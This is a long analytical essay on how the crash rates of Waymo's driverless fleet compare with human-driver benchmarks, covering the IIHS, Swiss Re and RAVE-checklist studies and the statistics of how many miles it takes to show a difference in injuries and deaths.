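Time of day is the best-studied omission. The mileage data behind the cells are annual averages, so they don't show when people drive. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added this information using Inrix traffic data for four counties where Waymo operates. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. People drive 1.5% of their miles overnight, and Waymo's share is about four times as large.

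Matching human drivers to Waymo's driving by place, day and hour gives a benchmark crash rate 1.41 to 1.71 times the rate for all drivers. Leaving out the hour therefore makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. It may make a fleet that stops before midnight, as Tesla's did in Austin, look safer than it is.

Weather is harder to assess. Waymo's cars don't operate in heavy fog, rain or blowing sand above certain thresholds, while human crash data include crashes in those conditions. If bad weather raises crash rates, this difference makes the fleet look safer by comparison. Chen and colleagues found no data on how much people drive in severe weather, and earlier studies disagree about its effect on crashes. They add that such weather is fairly rare where Waymo operates, which should limit the bias. Neither Waymo's cars nor the human drivers in the current comparison drive much in snow,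 so snow doesn't distort the results, but the comparison also provides no evidence about safety in snow.

Waymo and human crashes also happened on roads with different speed limits. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS preprint, matched Waymo with human drivers by urban area but did not use Waymo's finer map cells. Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of the Waymo crashes serious enough that they might have been reported to the police, but 8% of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's, happened on roads with limits above 45 mph.

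Driving on slower roads probably makes Waymo's crashes less severe, which makes the fleet look better than it should in comparisons of serious injuries. The effect on the total number of crashes is less clear, because slow downtown streets can have many crashes per mile. Comparing Waymo with human drivers in the same map cells should remove some of this difference, but nobody has the data on mileage by speed limit needed to check how much.

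A comparison of robotaxis with human drivers should not adjust for the speed each chooses. If a robotaxi keeps to a speed limit that people routinely break, its lower speed is part of how it drives, and adjusting for it would remove a real safety benefit from the comparison.

Trips also differ in purpose. A robotaxi stops frequently to pick people up, often in busy commercial areas, while many human trips are familiar commutes. Frequent kerbside stops might lead to more minor collisions, and commuters may know their roads better. Both would make the fleet's task harder, but nobody can say by how much without good ride-hail data.

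### The RAVE checklist

With so many choices available, a researcher could pick the ones that favour a preferred answer. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, which came out of a two-day meeting in Washington in January 2024, is meant to limit this. It makes fifteen recommendations on the validity, transparency and interpretation of studies that compare crash rates (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024, *RAVE Checklist*).

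Seven of the fifteen authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles: four for Waymo, two for Cruise and one for Torc Robotics. The others came from IIHS, insurers, universities and a German crash research institute. The checklist therefore has wide support among specialists, but the companies whose vehicles it covers helped write it.

It doesn't prescribe one group of human drivers. It requires a specific research question, and it treats "is this system safer than human drivers?" as too broad because the question leaves out the outcome, the place and the comparison group. Other requirements include:

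- dealing with differences in how the two sides report crashes, and using the same units for both
- making reasonable choices that lean towards underestimating the safety of the automated system
- identifying the major sources of uncertainty
- stating where the vehicles drove and whether a human supervised them
- describing the method in enough detail for others to repeat it
- drawing conclusions that follow logically from the research question

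Matching self-driving cars and human drivers on conditions such as place, time and weather is only "recommended" in the checklist, as are testing how much the result depends on the researcher's choices and fitting the conclusions to the study's limitations. Even the "required" items apply only where they are relevant or the data allow. A study could therefore satisfy the checklist and still compare a downtown self-driving fleet with suburban human drivers, as long as it discussed the limitation.

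The rule about leaning towards underestimation helps in judging the gaps in Waymo's benchmark. Leaving out the time of day is conservative, since it hides part of Waymo's advantage. Leaving out severe weather probably isn't conservative, so a careful study would need to estimate how large its effect could be. Waymo says its methods comply with the checklist and publishes its own assessment. It also says work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard.

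### Whether the average driver is too easy a standard

Teoh and colleagues warn that a driverless fleet is not "safe" just because its crash rate is lower than the human rate. The human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people actually drive rather than their best driving. A sober, attentive person deciding whether to take a robotaxi may reasonably want a comparison with drivers like themselves.

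Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the status quo. Drunk and distracted drivers cause injuries, and a vehicle that replaces them prevents some of those injuries. Leaving those drivers out of the benchmark would hide that benefit. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and see value in the average because it is simple and quick to calculate.

The reply is strongest if robotaxis replace a typical mix of local driving. But someone leaving a bar at 2 a.m. might otherwise have driven home drunk or called a human ride-hailing driver, who would probably have been sober. Robotaxis prevent fewer crashes in the second case. The available mileage data can't show how common each case is.

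Matching by hour makes this problem more important. Waymo estimates that across 127 million miles its fleet had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human crash rates are high at night partly because it is dark, which affects everyone on the road, and partly because more drivers are drunk or tired. A benchmark matched by hour includes both effects. That is appropriate for estimating how many crashes the fleet prevents, but it means that part of the software's measured advantage comes from not being drunk or tired.

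Crash data put a rough limit on how much this objection can matter. Let c be the average crash rate, p the share of crashed vehicles with an impaired, distracted or aggressive driver, and q the share of all miles that such drivers cover. The rate for everyone else is c(1 − p)/(1 − q). Nobody knows q, but it can't be negative, so this rate is at least c(1 − p).

Police-reported crashes in 2022 involved an average of 1.78 vehicles each. If, pessimistically, every crash involved exactly one bad driver, then bad drivers made up 1/1.78, or 56%, of the drivers in crashes, and the remaining drivers crash at no less than 44% of the average rate. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the rate for the remaining drivers is at least 1.65. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 59% below that minimum. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the minimum falls to about 1.12, and Waymo's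 rate is 40% below it.

This estimate applies a national ratio for crashes of all kinds, and crashes with two bad drivers would reduce the remaining advantage. Even so, drunk and careless drivers probably don't account for all of Waymo's lead on injury crashes. The estimate doesn't show how the fleet compares with an excellent driver, because the remaining group includes inexperienced and unskilled drivers.

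The choice of standard also affects what a lower crash rate can show about perception. A self-driving system is never drunk or distracted by a phone, however good or bad its perception is. So it would keep part of its lead over the average driver even if it recognised pedestrians no better than an attentive person does.

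## What the crash comparisons have found

The main comparisons all find that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. The overall reductions range from 68%, for crashes that a person would normally report to the police, to 95%, for crashes with a serious injury. Waymo contributed to most of this work. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers eleven types of crash, and Waymo extends the comparison on its safety data page as mileage grows. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. IIHS, which US car insurers fund, did its own analysis, but used mileage and crash reports from Waymo.

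| Study | Driverless miles | Result for Waymo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (interval 87% to 99%) | few crashes in some of the eleven types |
| Waymo's data page | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes | no error range for the correction for unreported crashes |
| Swiss Re, 2024 | 3.8 million | 76% fewer property-damage claims, no bodily-injury claims | too few miles for injury claims |
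| Swiss Re, later study | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims | only 11 claims against Waymo |
| IIHS | about 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | depends on judging written crash reports, with few crashes per city |

### Waymo's counts, from 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's early results rested on very few crashes. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles up to October 2023. It found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, or about three crashes in total, compared with 2.80 per million miles for human drivers. That is a reduction of 85%, and a fourth crash would have made it 80%. Jang quotes 80% for this study, and 55% for police-reported crashes.

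The 2025 paper extends the comparison to the end of January 2025, using Waymo's SGO reports and a matched human benchmark from police records. Waymo had significantly lower rates of crashes with injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries. Crashes between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the difference. Those with an injury were 96% less frequent, and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (interval 76% to 98%).

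Kusano and colleagues also found significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, fewer single-vehicle crashes, and fewer secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier collision). No crash type was significantly more common than it was among human drivers. For the rarest types, this is weak evidence that there was no increase, because a real one could go undetected in so few crashes.

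The latest edition of the data page runs to June 2026 and covers 271.3 million Waymo miles: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The total includes the 56.7 million miles in the 2025 paper, so the page is not independent confirmation of that result, but 79% of its miles are new. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent.

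The published figures imply that Waymo vehicles had three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The gaps in how Waymo counts these crashes could make its figure too low, but if the true number were five, the reduction would still be 91%.

The page combines the results of many software versions. Waymo says that most of the miles are now recent and that dividing them up would leave too few crashes in each part. A rough division is still possible using an older worked example on the page, which has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The current total is about 79, so about 45 happened in the next 200 million miles, or 0.22 per million. The rate seems to have halved, although changes in where the cars drive or in Waymo's counting rules may explain some of the drop.

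The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city: 65% in Los Angeles, 71% in Phoenix, 84% in Austin, 87% in Atlanta and 90% in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from differences in the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86. A large reduction in one city may therefore mean only that people crash more there.

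### What insurance claims add

The Swiss Re studies count third-party liability claims, in which someone outside the insured vehicle seeks payment for damage or injury. One advantage of claims is that they don't depend on the SGO or police reports. In the 2024 study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims.

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, reports that the later study counted nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles. The reported reductions of 88% and 92% imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would have had only about four bodily-injury claims in the earlier study's 3.8 million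 miles, so its count of zero was encouraging but not decisive.

When the later study compares Waymo only with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions are 86% for property-damage claims and 90% for bodily-injury claims. These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer bodily-injury claims than all cars combined, which is a small part of Waymo's lead. Waymo describes all four reductions as statistically significant. It lists the later study as still under peer review. Three of the 2024 study's six authors are also listed on Waymo's own crash papers.

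Liability claims and crash rates measure slightly different things. If a driver runs into the back of a stopped robotaxi, the robotaxi's owner will usually claim against that driver. Waymo's data page includes the crash, but the crash probably produces no claim against Waymo. Comparing liability claims therefore favours a fleet that other drivers often hit, which may help explain why the reductions in claims are so large.

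The human benchmark adjusts for postcode, and insurers traditionally assume that people drive near where they live. Jang points out that this assumption does not fit an automated fleet well. A San Francisco driver's claims may come from crashes on roads that Waymo never uses.

### How IIHS got from 736 crashes to 64

IIHS started with the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, and its researchers narrowed these to 736 crashes. They first removed hundreds of redundant records. They then removed about a quarter of the reported crashes because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash took place.

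The researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag deployed as reportable, but not one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable: 89 involving Waymo, 50 involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies.

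Waymo had 89 crashes, 25 of them with a person supervising. The other 64 happened over roughly 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. IIHS compared this with police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower. If IIHS had included the supervised crashes, the reduction would have been about 56%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to the 82% on Waymo's page.

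According to Jang, police were involved in 68% of the crashes that IIHS coders judged reportable, 42% of those they judged possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. The judgements clearly reflect a real difference between the crashes, but other coders might have drawn the line elsewhere. When Jang applied a language model to the same selection of crashes, it classified 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, a larger share than IIHS had. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, to about 79, the reduction would fall from 68% to 60%.

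Underreporting of human crashes may create a larger bias in the other direction. IIHS compares Waymo crashes that a person *should* report with human crashes that someone *did* report, and it says around half of all human crashes go unreported. If people reported only half of the crashes that meet the reasonable-person standard, the true human rate would be twice as high and Waymo's reduction would be 84%. That figure probably overstates the reduction, because many unreported crashes are too minor to meet the standard. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors that a light impact can damage, which makes a minor crash look costlier than it would in an ordinary car.

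Teoh and colleagues say that this method of reading individual reports is unsustainable as fleets grow, and IIHS president David Harkey says the current data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

### The disagreement over San Francisco

The IIHS result varies widely by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024. On Waymo's page, which covers 21 million miles in Austin, injury crashes there are 84% less frequent.

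The disagreement over San Francisco is harder to dismiss. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result for any city, while IIHS reports only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, its second-worst result for Waymo. For Phoenix and Los Angeles, the IIHS reductions are five or six percentage points larger than Waymo's.

Some of the gap comes from the human benchmark, because only Waymo's is adjusted for unreported crashes and for where in the city the fleet drives. If the 2024 location factor of 1.38 still holds, removing the two adjustments changes the result as follows:

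- As published, Waymo's rate is 0.67 against a human rate of 6.71, or 90% lower.
- Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate is 4.56 and Waymo's is 85% lower.
- Without the location adjustment either, the human rate is 3.31 and Waymo's is 80% lower.

The choice of outcome probably accounts for more of the difference. Across all four cities in the IIHS data, Waymo's injury crash rate was 19% of the human rate, but its police-reportable crash rate was 32% of the human rate, a percentage 1.7 times as high. Applying that ratio to San Francisco would turn the 80% reduction into about 66%. This estimate is loose because Phoenix and Los Angeles show no such drop between Waymo's injury figures and the IIHS figures.

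Going from 66% to 35% would still require Waymo's crash rate to be about twice as high. The years covered may matter, because the IIHS data stop at the end of 2024 and more than 80% of the miles on Waymo's page came later. The rate of airbag crashes across the whole fleet seems to have halved since early 2025, and a similar fall in San Francisco would explain most of the remaining difference. But neither analysis gives San Francisco's results year by year. The older IIHS figures for Phoenix and Los Angeles also look slightly better than Waymo's, when they should look worse if the fleet had improved everywhere.

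Chance may also account for part of it, since only some of the 64 crashes happened in San Francisco. When a sample is small, insurers combine a place's own record with the average for all places, and they call the weight given to its own record its credibility. Jang's pricing model, which uses 648 crashes of every severity in four cities, gives the cities' own records weights between 0.12 and 0.46. Each city's record therefore gets less than half the weight, even with about ten times as many crashes as IIHS had. This makes the IIHS figure for San Francisco a poor guide to that city alone, and the Austin figure a worse one.

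Researchers could settle much of this by repeating the IIHS coding on crashes from 2025 and 2026, using Waymo's finer location matching. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and the miles in each map cell. Until then, "90% safer in San Francisco" is a claim about injuries under one benchmark, and the advantage can look much smaller under another, as with the 35% figure.

### The crashes that fall least

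Waymo's page also breaks down the injury crashes by type. These are the main ones, with the number that human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
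| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes but only 17% of those in the human benchmark. Without them, the overall reduction would be about 89% instead of 82%. Kusano and colleagues did not list them among the crash types with significant reductions in injury crashes at 56.7 million miles. With almost five times as many miles, the reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes is now statistically significant.

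Rear-end crashes include both hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. In the IIHS analysis, which separates the two, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. This difference is expected if the software drives well, because a car has much more control over whether it hits the vehicle ahead than over whether the one behind hits it.

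Airbag deployments show a similar pattern. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent than the human benchmark, while those in which the Waymo car's own airbag deployed were 95% less frequent. So in most of Waymo's airbag crashes, only another vehicle's airbag deployed. Front airbags respond to frontal impacts, so a car that hits a Waymo car from behind is more likely than the Waymo car to have its airbags deploy.

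Two types of crash show no clear reduction in airbag crashes. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes where human drivers would have had 13, and 19 secondary crashes where they would have had 30. Neither difference is statistically significant. Head-on crashes can be very severe, so even nine deserve attention.

According to Jang, Favarò and colleagues found in 2017 that most crashes in California's early tests of automated cars were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the automated one, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped. Jang's recent data show a similar pattern in sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction, where 65% of driverless cars were stationary at impact, against 6% of human-driven ones. The software may still be partly to blame, because a stationary car may have stopped in an awkward place.

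### Worse results at dusk and in turns

An earlier study had less favourable results. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven ones. Their matched case-control design compares accidents under similar conditions instead of dividing crashes by miles. Automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most scenarios, but Jang reports that the study found them 5.25 times as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as likely when turning.

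These results don't apply directly to driverless cars, because the sample includes vehicles with driver-assistance systems, and some of the accidents happened while a person was supposed to be supervising. The sample also contains only accidents. If test vehicles did more of their driving at dusk than ordinary cars do, and the matching didn't remove that difference, their accidents at dusk would look too common even if each mile were no more dangerous.

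The later evidence on turning is more favourable. Waymo's 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections is calculated per mile of fully driverless operation, and it covers many of the situations in which turning is dangerous. There is no comparable evidence for dawn and dusk, because Waymo's page does not separate its results by light. Low sun and fading light could plausibly cause problems for cameras, so the dawn and dusk finding needs to be tested with driverless mileage.

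### What the other companies leave out

Nearly everything above concerns Waymo. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* describes it as the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage. IIHS therefore could not calculate crash rates from its crash counts for Cruise and Zoox.

Companies also don't have to tell NHTSA whether a person was supervising the miles they drive, which matters for any company that moves gradually from supervised to driverless operation. Tesla must report its robotaxi crashes in the US, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles those robotaxis drove unsupervised. Miles that Tesla owners drove with driver assistance can't substitute for that number. The SGO doesn't cover Baidu's robotaxis in China, so the US crash data can't support a conclusion about them.

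*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* used mileage that companies reported to California's Public Utilities Commission. At the time, Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles in its pilot programme, and Cruise had driven about three-quarters of a million across its pilot and public service. Cruise's crash rate was higher than Waymo's. These were early miles and the count included minor crashes, but the difference is a good reason not to use Waymo's record as evidence for other companies' cars.

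### Objections to the comparisons

Some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of modern safety equipment. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking, because Waymo compares new vehicles with expensive sensors to a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers.

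Waymo's figures suggest that such braking can explain only a little of the difference in crash rates. Waymo says the braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that crashes of this type make up about a quarter of all crashes. Giving it to every human driver would prevent roughly one crash in eight. If injury crashes fell by the same proportion, the human benchmark would drop from 3.77 to 3.30 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 80% lower. The insurance comparison with newer cars also suggests that braking explains little of the difference, as does the large reduction in crashes at intersections, where Waymo says current safety systems are much less effective.

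According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo publishes rates for minor collisions in its downloadable data, and outsiders can check its calculations. But Koopman is right about events that aren't crashes, such as blocked streets, because crash rates leave them out. Waymo says its crash results are not meant to establish whether the system is safe enough.

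Raw totals can mislead in the opposite direction, by overstating the danger. Infobae also cites 797 federally reported Waymo crashes in six months. If those months were the first half of 2026, Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles during that time and had about eight reported crashes per million miles. That is around twelve times its rate of injury crashes, so the great majority of the reports involved no injury.

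Another objection is that crash rates per mile driven hide the extra exposure from miles robotaxis drive without passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. A robotaxi may therefore drive almost two miles for every mile a passenger travels, while a private car usually takes its driver straight to the destination.

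Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, so it could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo argues that crashes would rise only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%, which is much too low a threshold. If Waymo drives two miles for each human mile it replaces, injury crashes fall by 64%, instead of the 82% expected if it drives one. For someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own car, 64% is the more relevant figure, although a human ride-hailing driver also covers empty miles between passengers.

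## How many miles it takes to show a difference

Waymo's crash rates are well below the human benchmarks, but a fleet can also have a low rate by chance. Premise 2 of the argument requires a difference too large to be due to chance. The number of miles needed to show this depends mostly on how rare the crashes are and how large the difference is. Waymo has driven far more than enough miles to show a difference in injury crashes, but not enough to show one in deaths.

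### The rule of three

Researchers usually model crash counts with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, whatever happened on earlier miles. If a fleet averages λ crashes per mile and drives n miles, it can expect λn crashes. The probability that it has exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

For k = 0, this is simply e^(−λn). Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a certain kind of crash, and its operator claims that its true rate is below r. If the true rate were r or more, the probability of such a clean record would be at most e^(−rn). That probability falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, which is about 3. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the operator therefore needs a crash-free distance of

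n ≈ 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a fleet with a rate of r or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a fleet that passes has a 95% probability of having a rate below r.

The rule is useful for reading Waymo's city results. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of them. But it has driven very different distances in the three cities:

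| City | Waymo miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Highest Waymo rate compatible with no crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Waymo's rate is clearly below the human rate in Los Angeles and only just below it in Austin. In Atlanta, the fleet has had no serious-injury crash so far, but its true rate could still be more than 50% higher than that of human drivers.

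### From 275 million miles to 215 billion

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover this distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

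That is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate precisely, or to show a modest improvement over human drivers:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
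| The rate is below the human rate, when it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The margin of error on a count of x events is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Reducing that share to 20% takes 96 events, and at the rate of deaths for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles.

The miles needed to show an improvement also depend on the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists. If h is the human rate and A is the true improvement, then

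n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A) / (A²h)

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. A 20% improvement in deaths takes 11 billion miles. With only 5 billion miles, the test would miss the improvement half the time. For a 5% improvement, the requirement is 215 billion miles, because A is squared in the denominator.

Under the same formula, a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes, at about 82%, was large enough to detect within a few million miles. For differences that large, however, the expected number of events is below the 30 or so that the formula's approximation needs, so researchers have to use exact Poisson probabilities.

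Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Fleets have since grown much faster than the two assumed in their example. Waymo drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take less than a year and a half, but 11 billion would still take about 55 years.

Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they treat the human rate as exactly known. One year's crashes give only an estimate of it, drivers leave many injuries unreported, and the rate changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994). Chance variation in the human rate matters very little. Waymo recalculated a comparison of airbag crashes as if human drivers had covered far fewer miles, and the error bars barely changed as long as the human total stayed above 100 million. But more human miles cannot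 correct for unreported injuries or an outdated benchmark.

### Serious injuries

Waymo's figures imply three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. A fleet would have three or fewer crashes only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 8.77, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.62. Dividing both limits by 58 puts Waymo's rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

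Waymo could conceivably have missed two more crashes because of gaps in its counting, and including them would change the interval to 3% to 20%. It would have to have missed about 40 serious-injury crashes for chance to be a plausible explanation for the difference.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo's cars may drive on slower roads than the human drivers in the comparison, and crashes on slower roads are less severe. If the right benchmark were half as high, at 29 crashes, the interval would still put Waymo's rate at least 70% below it.

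### Deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.96 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The chance of having none would be e^(−2.96), or 5.2%. Even a perfect record would therefore fall just short of the usual standard, and each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
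| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A fleet whose true death rate is 80% below the human one has only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, which it must do to pass the test at that distance. At 578 million miles, it can pass with up to two deaths, and its chance of passing rises to 87%.

If a self-driving fleet had two deaths over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have ten, the difference would be clearly significant. That distance is about 917 million miles, which Waymo would reach in the second half of 2029 at its early-2026 pace. The estimate would still be rough. The confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.22, so the fleet's death rate could be anywhere from 2% to 72% of the human rate.

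#### Deaths and fatal crashes

The national figure counts people killed, while fleet statistics count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, so comparing the two tends to make a fleet look worse than it is. SGO reports give only the highest injury severity in each crash, so outsiders can use them to count fatal crashes but not deaths.

The choice can decide the result. Suppose fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles and 1.1 deaths on average. The human rate is then 1.09 × 1.5/1.1, or 1.49 involvements per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had about four over Waymo's distance. They would have none 1.8% of the time and at most one 8.9% of the time, so a fleet with no fatal involvements would pass the test and a fleet with one would fail. The test counts every involvement, including crashes in which another driver runs into a stopped robotaxi.

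The national rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving. It covers all roads and all vehicles, including motorcycles, which had about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's comparison covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in a few cities, and fatal-crash rates differ several-fold between cities. A proper test needs a local benchmark, which would change the required mileage in proportion.

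Waymo has published fatal-crash benchmarks but does not yet report how its own record compares with them. It says it has not driven enough miles in its areas to detect a significant difference, and will run the comparison when a power analysis indicates that one may be detectable. Planning the test in advance is sensible because a company that checked every quarter and announced the first favourable result would have more than a 5% chance of claiming an improvement that didn't exist.

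The published data do set an upper limit on the fatal-crash rate. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that comparison were fatal, apart from any still waiting for a police report. Three crashes in 271.3 million miles are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 2.9 per 100 million miles. The fatal-crash rate cannot be higher than the category's rate, so it is at most about twice the illustrative human rate of 1.49. This rules out a very dangerous fleet but doesn't show that the fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do.

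The large reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But the two need not fall equally, because a fleet could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills someone when it appears. Three expected deaths are too few to reveal such a fault.

### An older limit

Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, described this difficulty for safety-critical software in 1993, before it arose for driverless cars. Their main conclusion, as summarised in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), was that some systems need such high reliability that no feasible amount of failure-free testing can establish it on its own. They called such targets "ultra-high reliability".

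Some developers aim for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers, or about 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 27.5 billion miles without a death, which is more than a century of driving at Waymo's early-2026 pace.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about future failures than people may expect. Suppose someone has no initial opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the next n miles will also be failure-free is only one half. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles without a failure would therefore have an even chance of driving another 275 million without one.

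### Starting from a belief about the car

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge by starting with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updating those probabilities as the miles accumulate. But when failures are very rare, the result depends heavily on the prior, and nobody can justify a complete prior in detail.

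Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, extended it to cars that sometimes fail, and the 2020 paper develops it further. The assessor states only two beliefs about the death rate per mile:

- There is a probability θ that the rate is at or below an engineering goal ε.
- The rate cannot be below some tiny floor, because tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.

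Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence in the claim that the rate is below a required limit p. If there have been no deaths, this worst prior allows only two rates. It puts probability θ at exactly ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining probability just above p. A car far above the limit would probably have killed someone already, so a clean record counts strongly against it. A car barely above the limit is the hardest kind of unsafe car to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is

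θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

In Zhao and colleagues' example, p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the goal, ε, is a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, while an assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

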